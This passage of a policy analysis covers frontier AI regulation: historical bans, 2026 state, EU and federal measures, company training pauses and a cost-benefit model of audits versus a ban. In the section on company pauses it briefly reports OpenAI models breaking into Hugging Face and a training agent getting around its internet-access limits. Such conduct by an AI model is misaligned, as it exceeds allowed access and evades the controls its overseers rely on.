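| Recombinant-DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | By scientists, voluntarily | No case | By colleagues; apparently obeyed | 7 months, then safety rules |
| Bans on reproductive cloning, from 1997 | In dozens of countries; US federal bills failed | Hardly tested | No confirmed birth | So far |
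| Bans on heritable embryo editing | In dozens of countries; US spending clause | Chinese court convicted He | One known breach, found after the twins' birth | So far |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | By the White House | No major ruling | Through federal grants; ten of 21 projects exempted | 38 months, then review |
| Gain-of-function order, May 2025 | By the president | No major ruling by the end of 2025 | Through federal grants | No fixed end |
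| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1975 | 188 states | Not a matter for courts | No inspectors; secret Soviet programme | Still in force |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | By three governments | Not a matter for courts | Rivals could detect large tests | 34 months, until Moscow resumed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, from 1963 | Yes, without France or China | Not a matter for courts | Tests easy to detect | Yes, but tests moved underground |
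| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Signed, never in force | Not a matter for courts | Monitoring stations | Mostly observed |

The court column contains little because scientists adopted some of these measures voluntarily, while others were conditions on grants or promises between states. None of them is a precedent for an American government criminalizing a whole field of academic research.

### What the lasting bans had in common

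The success of earlier bans seems to have depended most on how little the banned technology was worth to the people who had to give it up. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from the crossbow to cluster bombs. They conclude that military value is the most important influence on whether states want a ban, and that most successful bans covered weapons that were not particularly effective. Cloning fits the same pattern. Few people want a cloned baby, but research cloning promised medical treatments, and that promise was enough to block a wider ban. Frontier AI is very valuable to those who would have to give it up, because companies expect large profits from it and governments expect military advantages.

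A ban is also easier to maintain when few actors are able to break it. Only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1963, and three of them wrote that year's test ban treaty. A ban on large frontier AI training runs would largely share this advantage, since a few companies in two countries do most of them, but tens of thousands of people could continue the research. A ban can still survive with many capable actors if few of them want to break it. Fertility clinics and genetics laboratories all over the world have much of what they would need to edit embryos, but hardly any have tried.

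Most of the lasting bans covered something detectable. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and a cloned child would be hard to hide for long if anyone wanted recognition for it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems failed significantly. It concludes that this record justifies qualified optimism about verifying limits on AI development that needs a great deal of compute. Small AI experiments are more like biological research, where a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI is probably even harder to verify than biological weapons, partly because software is intangible.

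Where no inspectors enforced a ban, researchers were deterred largely by their peers' disapproval. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui within days of his announcement that he had created gene-edited babies, and his university dismissed him. In AI, by contrast, a researcher who finds a better training method is rewarded with a higher salary and a famous paper. Disapproval can also fade quickly. Climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, which would cool the planet deliberately, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. After one prominent figure broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. The group doubts that a taboo would take hold in AI, where so many people have already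 invested their careers.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies often slow down valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, without a treaty or a world government. Her examples include nuclear energy, human cloning and many kinds of medical research, such as work on a strep A vaccine. American regulators banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

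AI Impacts has studied three cases in detail, and its page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up in each:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives |

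The usual objection is that no earlier technology offered its developers as much money and power as AI, and AI Impacts partly concedes this. It says the biggest reason to doubt its historical cases is that nobody could easily have collected the value. An oil company that cooled the planet could not have charged everyone who benefited, and vaccine makers might have gained little by finishing two months sooner. The actual financial incentive may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies can charge for what they build, and AI Impacts expects them to capture its value more easily than the developers of nuclear power or geoengineering could.

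Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, since their military value is enormous. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. But nuclear-armed allies protected or pressured many of those states. The leading powers also kept their own weapons, whereas a ban on frontier AI research would require them to stop too.

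Grace answers that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, however much they expect to earn. But only those who believe this have a reason to hold back, and so far most companies and governments do not believe it.

The historical record supports the view that people can steer technology, but gives much less support to the idea that governments could stop a profitable technology already in wide use. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, argue that full automation is inevitable. An essay from the Cosmos Institute disagrees, on the grounds that people have steered technology before. AI Impacts adds that even the degree of restraint achieved with nuclear power might be too little for AI, because two reactors are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone.

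### Which cases should count?

Any success rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because each list selects cases based on their outcomes. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects technologies that people resisted, so it cannot show how often people gave in. The table of bans above leaves out nearly all the proposals that no one adopted. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. One lesson researchers draw from the plan's failure, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

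Leaving out proposed bans that were never adopted can greatly change the success rate. Suppose campaigners proposed 50 bans, governments adopted six and three lasted. The success rate would be 50% among adopted bans but only 6% among all proposals.

By contrast, Maas suggests that historians may undercount restraint because people remember the weapons that armies built and forget those that were only designed. One example is Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. But governments abandoned many of these projects because they cost too much or their backers lost a bureaucratic fight, so these cases are weak evidence of whether fear of a technology can stop it.

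The right comparison also depends on the level of restriction. A complete ban is closest to the recombinant-DNA moratorium and the gain-of-function pauses, which halted research in active and useful fields. The three of these halts that have ended lasted 7, 12 and 38 months, and researchers then resumed work under safety rules or case-by-case review. A pause on large training runs also resembles the nuclear test moratorium, which lasted 34 months. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, want restrictions that could last for decades.

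The bans on cloned and edited babies are better precedents for a prohibition of superintelligence, because they too forbid a product that is not on sale. But they still make such a prohibition look more feasible than it is. Maas observes that states and companies found it easier to abandon technologies that would take many years to build and earn nothing along the way. Every step towards superintelligence so far, by contrast, has given companies something to sell.

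Past bans may be a poor guide if AI itself changes politics. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that political will could grow dramatically as AI transforms the world. He borrows the example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. The war is good evidence that frightened governments can make huge efforts, but weaker evidence that a ban is feasible, because the Allies were racing to build weapons, including the atomic bomb, while a ban would require rivals to stop together. Carlsmith still expects a halt of several decades to be hard to sustain.

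## Which weaker measures have been adopted, and do they bind?

By December 2026 no government had passed a law to pause or ban frontier training. Several had passed milder laws, which mostly required companies to publish safety plans, report accidents or accept outside checks. In the United States, measures to stop or delay a model existed only as bills, government requests or companies' own promises. The European Union and China had gone further by letting officials keep a model off the market.

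### Disclosure laws in the states

California's SB 53 was the first of the American frontier AI laws. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

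SB 53 largely lets developers write their own rules and then holds them to those rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework promised. OpenAI denied it. A company can reduce its risk of breaking the law by promising less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. He expects companies to give the state one document and keep another "for real" if they need to.

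The fines are also small. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity probably deters these companies more than the fines do.

As of December 2026, New York's RAISE Act is not yet binding. From January 2027, it will require safety plans similar to those California requires, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

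### From disclosure to audits

Illinois has moved to level 2 with SB 315, which requires annual audits. Auditors can check whether a company is keeping its promises, but they cannot necessarily stop the model if they find a problem. California is moving in the same direction, since Newsom's September order speeds up the state's own law on independent oversight.

Congress has considered a stricter version, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a draft in June. It would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The audit rules would expire after three years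 unless Congress renewed them.

Trahan and Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, which might please Democrats. But losing Obernolte would make it harder to find the 11 Republican senators needed to override a veto.

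For now, federal testing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). These agreements give officials early information, but companies can leave them. Mowshowitz notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and doubts that the tests have any power to constrain them.

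### Europe's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its maker must normally test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the maker to restrict or withdraw it.

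A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

These powers were four months old in December 2026, and the Commission works slowly. Under the Digital Services Act, a similar law for online platforms, it opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. A fine under the AI Act in 2026 would have been surprisingly quick, so the lack of one would be weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

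The power to withdraw a model belongs at level 3, but it covers only the European market. An American company could keep training the same model at home and sell it elsewhere. Because losing European customers would be expensive, the Commission has influence over how companies release models, but much less over whether they build them.

### Approval before release

Since August 2023, China has required something close to a licence for chatbots offered to the public. Companies generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which pays particular attention to political content. The rules do not apply to models that companies develop but do not offer to the public. China's system shows that a government can approve AI products one by one, but China has not used it to limit frontier training.

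In the United States, Trump appeared to reject licensing in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3(c) says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that a White House economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for such language. Read literally, the clause only limits what officials can do under this section. It does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or officials from using powers they have under other laws.

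The order instead set up a voluntary review. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a way for developers to consult the government before release. Developers can give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they share it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says the original proposal was 90 days.

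Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* argues that these arrangements could become the basis for a mandatory system, because a licensing office would need a reliable test of when a model becomes dangerous. But the tests cover only cybersecurity, so a model could pass them and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

The government soon went beyond voluntary review. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) concludes that the review is voluntary in name only.

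The think tank often criticizes Trump, but its evidence shows that the government can delay a release without a licensing law. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Delaying releases this way is still a weak form of licensing. The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it, so companies have no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. A later president could also drop the arrangement.

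In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a more formal arrangement, with an independent watchdog modelled on FINRA (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). FINRA is the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers.

Under any licensing system, regulators would have to decide which models are safe enough. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. This is a serious problem for level 3. It would be less serious if regulators refused a licence whenever they were unsure, but that would come close to imposing a pause.

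### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would cover levels 1 to 4. Its five principles are:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block those with unacceptable risks.
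- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A newly trained model could not help develop more capable successors for 60 to 90 days.
- Companies would have to stop training or using a model if its abilities passed certain limits before its safeguards had improved enough.

The Turkish article *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, yapay zeka mevzuatı için 5 ilke* says Amodei suggested bank supervision as a model for the evaluators. American bank examiners can work inside large banks and inspect records the public never sees. Amodei had already called in June for mandatory tests like those for aircraft, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic Üst Yöneticisi Amodei'den yapay zeka için bağlayıcı düzenleme çağrısı*, so the main addition is the waiting period.

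Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants the wait to stop AI models from building their successors faster than people can study them. A regulator could extend the wait.

The effect on today's research would probably be modest. In November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in AI research.

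Call the old speed 1 and the new speed 2. Without help from AI, the speed would be about 1.2. Suppose Anthropic trained a new frontier model every 180 days and used no AI at all in its research during a 90-day wait. Its average speed would be

(90 × 1.2 + 90 × 2) ÷ 180 = 1.6,

which is a fifth slower. The real slowdown would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

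The wait would matter much more if AI could do nearly all the research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then limit a company to four to six generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, however fast the models worked. That is still very fast. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

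Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety work. By the same calculation, two weeks would slow its research by 3% at most. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The obvious reason is commercial. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead. A law would make its American competitors wait too.

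A waiting period would be hard to enforce from outside the company. A model that helps design its successor leaves no trace visible by satellite, and AI companies already use their models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. The law would have to say which of these tasks count as improving a future model. Evaluators inside the company could check logs to see what the new model had been doing, so the fourth principle nearly requires the third.

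Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what "pacing" AI would mean or how to enforce it. In an essay published 12 days later, Amodei answers part of this objection by naming an interval, but he describes the proposal as an early outline, not a bill. No legislature had adopted a mandatory waiting period by early December.

### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work in 2026, which is the closest anyone has come to level 5. None of these halts applied a common compute threshold or bound a competitor.

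OpenAI acted first, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) intended to prepare its latest models for deployment. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused much more after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

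Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training. It then postponed the main training run (pretraining) of its next frontier model from November to January. The Greek news site Infocom reports that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that Amodei denied a security incident had caused the delay. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic also delayed using a frontier model internally.

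| Company and month | What it stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Training in higher-risk environments, and outside cyber tests | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
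| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

No government inspector had a general right to check any of this. Anthropic did, however, give six METR researchers employee-like access from mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so the researchers could not tell the public everything. Mowshowitz says that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

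Securities law may be a stronger check on Anthropic. The company sold shares to the public in November and said in its prospectus that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. A deliberately false statement in a prospectus could lead to lawsuits or prosecution. But investors cannot easily tell whether a company delayed a run for safety or for ordinary technical reasons. One critic on social media accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint.

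Rivals did not stop either. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and one of its executives told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

These episodes show that a frontier company can interrupt training for weeks and survive. They are much weaker evidence that companies would accept a pause of a year or more, because each company chose what to stop and when to start again.

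### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. The audits would belong at level 2. But a company could abandon the accord without breaking any law on AI, so the accord binds less than a disclosure law at level 1.

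The accord was easy to adopt because it needed no vote in Congress. It could also have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might face a case, but one that openly withdrew would be much less likely to face one.

Infocom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that the public could be in danger if even one company broke its commitments. His warning is a reason to prefer law to promises, including his own company's 14-day wait.

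### Limits on data centres

American voters have been much more willing to restrict data centres than AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

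Some data centre measures impose waiting periods of around 180 days, while others require public approval for large projects. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, voted for outright bans by 76% and 77%. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), a Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

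Voters mostly acted for reasons other than the danger of superintelligence. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) lists electricity costs and local control among their concerns. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) adds water use, air pollution and the placement of data centres in Black and Latino communities. It also cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, the industry can lose a vote even when it far outspends its opponents.

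As limits on AI, though, these measures do little so far. The most common type of cap is 25 megawatts. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, a site of that size could run 25,000 H100s. If each chip managed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (25,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 8 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about three months. Companies can also build in another town, divide training between sites or use existing centres. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

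Local limits would affect frontier AI more if enough places adopted them to make new sites scarce. Even then, they could help the largest companies, because existing data centres would face less competition and might charge higher rents. The limits are relatively likely to last, because measures adopted by ballot can be more durable than ordinary local rules, according to National Law Review.

### Attempts to override the states

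Most American limits on frontier AI come from states, so Congress could override, or "preempt", them by passing a weak national law. Technology companies prefer one set of rules to fifty. Their trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on these laws in July 2025, supporters failed to attach preemption to that year's defence bill. In March 2026, Republican leaders and the White House considered adding it to a package on children's online safety, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan offered federal audits in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about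 how companies build AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the draft would have brought the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours.

Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's reply that the commission has no such authority. Generally, only Congress or a court can set aside a valid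 state law.

A lawsuit can push a state to weaken an AI law even without a ruling. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had decided, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's law was not specific to frontier models, but a state with a frontier law could come under the same pressure.

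The dispute in Congress has since moved in the states' favour. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum that would let stricter state laws stand. Amodei also wants a federal minimum. If Democrats pass that version, Trump can veto it, and the existing state laws will remain. Divided government therefore blocks stronger federal rules but protects levels 1 and 2 in the states.

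### How the levels compare

The table applies the four tests to all seven levels. For levels 3 to 7, the court column assumes that Congress has passed a carefully drafted law.

| Level | Can it be adopted? | Will it survive in court? | Can officials enforce it? | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Yes; law in California and the EU, and in New York from January | Probably, though companies may challenge forced speech | Yes, but American fines are small | Probably, unless Congress overrides the states |
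| 2. Testing and audit | Yes; law in Illinois and the EU, voluntary at US federal level | Probably | Yes, if auditors get real access | Probably, with the same threat from Congress |
| 3. Licensing or blocking power | In part; EU and Chinese law, informal pressure in the US | Moderate risk | Yes for known companies, but tests may miss dangers | In the US, it depends on the president |
| 4. Waiting periods | No law; Anthropic's 14-day trial | Moderate risk | Only with evaluators inside companies | Unknown |
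| 5. Pause above a compute threshold | No law; short halts that companies chose | Moderate risk | Yes for large training runs | Probably months, and longer only if China joins |
| 6. Cap or prohibition of superintelligence | Unlikely before 2029 because of the veto | Moderate to high risk | A high cap is enforceable; a prohibition depends on its definition | Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap |
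| 7. Complete ban | Very unlikely; few voters want it | Very high risk | Not for small experiments | Past halts on research lasted 7 to 38 months |

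## Do weaker measures lead towards a ban or replace it?

The measures that are easiest to adopt may do little about the danger that supporters of a ban want to prevent. California could pass its disclosure law partly because companies can obey it and still train whatever they like. A complete ban would stop them, but few voters want one and the president would veto it. Anyone deciding which to campaign for has to weigh what a measure would achieve against the chance of getting it:

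value of pursuing a measure = chance that effort gets it adopted × chance that officials enforce it × risk it removes if they do

The first term measures only the difference that effort makes, so campaigning for a law that would pass anyway adds no value. The last term is the fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points. The inputs below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Example | Measure | Adopted | Enforced | Risk removed | Value |
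|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: audits work fairly well | Audits | 40% | 80% | 1 point | 0.32 points |
| | Complete ban | 1% | 30% | 20 points | 0.06 points |
| B: audits do almost nothing | Audits | 40% | 80% | 0.05 points | 0.016 points |
| | Complete ban | 1% | 30% | 20 points | 0.06 points |

The examples differ only in how much risk audits remove, and that difference determines which measure is the better target. With these chances of adoption and enforcement, a ban has to remove 107 times as much risk as audits to be the better target. If audits remove a full point, a ban can't meet that threshold, because no measure can remove more than 100 points. In example A, perfect enforcement would raise the ban's value only to 0.2, which is still too low to make it the better target. A disaster could make the ban the better target in that example by raising its chance of adoption above about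 5%.

### How much risk would weak rules remove?

Supporters of a ban think weak rules would remove very little risk. Scher and colleagues mention tight licensing, early help for defenders and a joint international AI project as alternatives, but they consider preventing superintelligence the only acceptable policy because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align such a system. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a pause supporter's reply to the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that audits are largely meant to reveal whether a model is too dangerous, and that finding this out removes no risk unless someone then stops the model.

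Incremental reformers expect weak rules to remove some risk now and more later. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht proposes starting with transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, then building a closely supervised market for outside audits. Governments would use what the auditors learn to write targeted rules, but he doesn't specify what those rules should contain. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, favours measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own development.

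In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) asks why people who want rules on catastrophic risk so often oppose the bills that would create them. Suppose one bill is certain to pass and a stronger one would remove twice as much risk. If Congress will pass only one of them, holding out for the stronger bill makes sense only if it has more than a 50% chance of passing.

Others think strict measures would do harm, which makes the last term of the formula negative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic steps to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble electricity or the internet. They want society to become better at absorbing harm. They also want policymakers to reduce uncertainty about AI, and some reporting rules might help with that.

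The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) opposes both a ban and a coordinated slowdown. It argues that large companies can bear the cost of rules more easily than new competitors, and that an international system could import foreign limits on speech. If that is right, an easily adopted slowdown would do more harm than a proposed ban that never passes.

### Do milder rules build the machinery of a ban?

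The formula treats each measure separately, but adopting one can change the chances of another. In example B, an audit law removes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 points of risk once a legislature has adopted it. If the law also raised the chance of a ban from 1% to 2%, it would remove another 0.06 points. So people who expect little from audits themselves may still care a great deal about how an audit law affects the chance of a ban.

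Barnett gives the main reason to expect mild rules to lead to strict ones. A government that wants to slow AI, or require certain safety techniques, must be able to monitor training within its borders, and it would need largely the same infrastructure to halt development.

This argument is much weaker for the mildest rules. Barnett accepts that monitoring every training run may not be relevant to a system based on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety. Such a system would also largely not help with monitoring. Inspectors can't use state disclosure laws to locate chips, though these laws may give officials practice in judging technical claims and encourage employees to report dangers. Barnett would extend reporting to AI capabilities and stocks of hardware, and suggests permanent inspectors as a further option.

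Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* also argues that governments should keep their options open, but it is much warier of strict rules. It warns that overly strict rules could drive development to countries with less oversight, and that a general principle of caution gives little guidance on what to regulate. A government could therefore start building expertise without deciding whether it will ever want a ban. But opponents may resist a register of chips because of what a later government could do with it.

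Scher and colleagues sketch a route from transparency to their full agreement in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. The two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
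3. They negotiate the cap on training and the research restrictions, and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on alignment and the social effects of superintelligence.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

The 2026 talks produced a few parts of the first two stages, such as a channel for reporting incidents, but no joint tracking of chips. The hardest step is from the second stage to the third, because governments would have to go from sharing information about a race to ending it, and nothing in the first two stages guarantees that they will. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it as a plan.

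Weaker measures have led to a ban in some cases and replaced it in others. In 1985 governments signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer that mainly covered research and sharing information. Two years later they agreed to halve the use of CFCs, the main chemicals damaging it, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. Meanwhile, scientists had found the hole over Antarctica, and manufacturers were developing substitutes to sell. For nuclear tests, the comprehensive treaty came 33 years after the partial ban. Frontier AI looks more like the nuclear case, since nobody can offer companies or armies a substitute for it.

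Starting with weaker measures also takes time. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then after three years of transparency measures, governments would need a compute limit 27 times lower to stop the same model. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should begin with imperfect safety commitments and revise them often, because waiting for mature research could take decades. But revision can also weaken a rule, as it did in Colorado.

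### Do weak rules use up the will to do more?

Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield fear Amodei's plan for testing and blocking models could produce "safety-washing or regulatory capture", with companies continuing dangerously under official approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, had made a related complaint about an earlier essay by Amodei, accusing him of presenting himself as the sensible middle ground and so narrowing the range of actions that people consider.

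Company warnings could also have the opposite effect. TechRadar suggests that developers' talk of slowing down gives Sanders's ban some of the credibility it needs. Critics would find it harder to call the bill hysterical when the people building the technology say it is moving too fast.

Experiments on climate policy suggest that a weak policy can reduce support for a strong one. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments in which people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a cheaper measure that signed households up for green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the tax seem less costly and explained how little the default would achieve. If people respond to AI policy the same way, supporters of a ban could back audits with less risk to their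 main goal by being frank about what audits cannot do.

Americans have shown no sign of complacency so far. In March 2026, two months after California's law took effect, most adults still said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and Illinois has gone further than California. This is weak evidence, since most Americans live outside those states and may never have heard of the laws. No state has gone on to adopt a pause.

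A weak federal law could replace stronger rules more directly, by overriding state laws. Barnett expects a halt to become politically harder as people come to depend on AI, investors bet on further progress and AI companies gain influence. If weaker rules do not slow these changes, support for a ban could shrink even if nobody mistakes the rules for a solution.

In example A, audits remove 0.8 points of risk once adopted, while a 1% chance of a ban removes only 0.06 points in expectation, so it hardly matters if audits replace the ban. In example B, audits would do more harm than good if they cut the ban's chance by over two-thirds. Replacing a ban would be a greater danger after a disaster. If a ban then had a 20% chance and a milder law replaced it entirely, the expected loss would be 1.2 points, more than the audits remove in either example.

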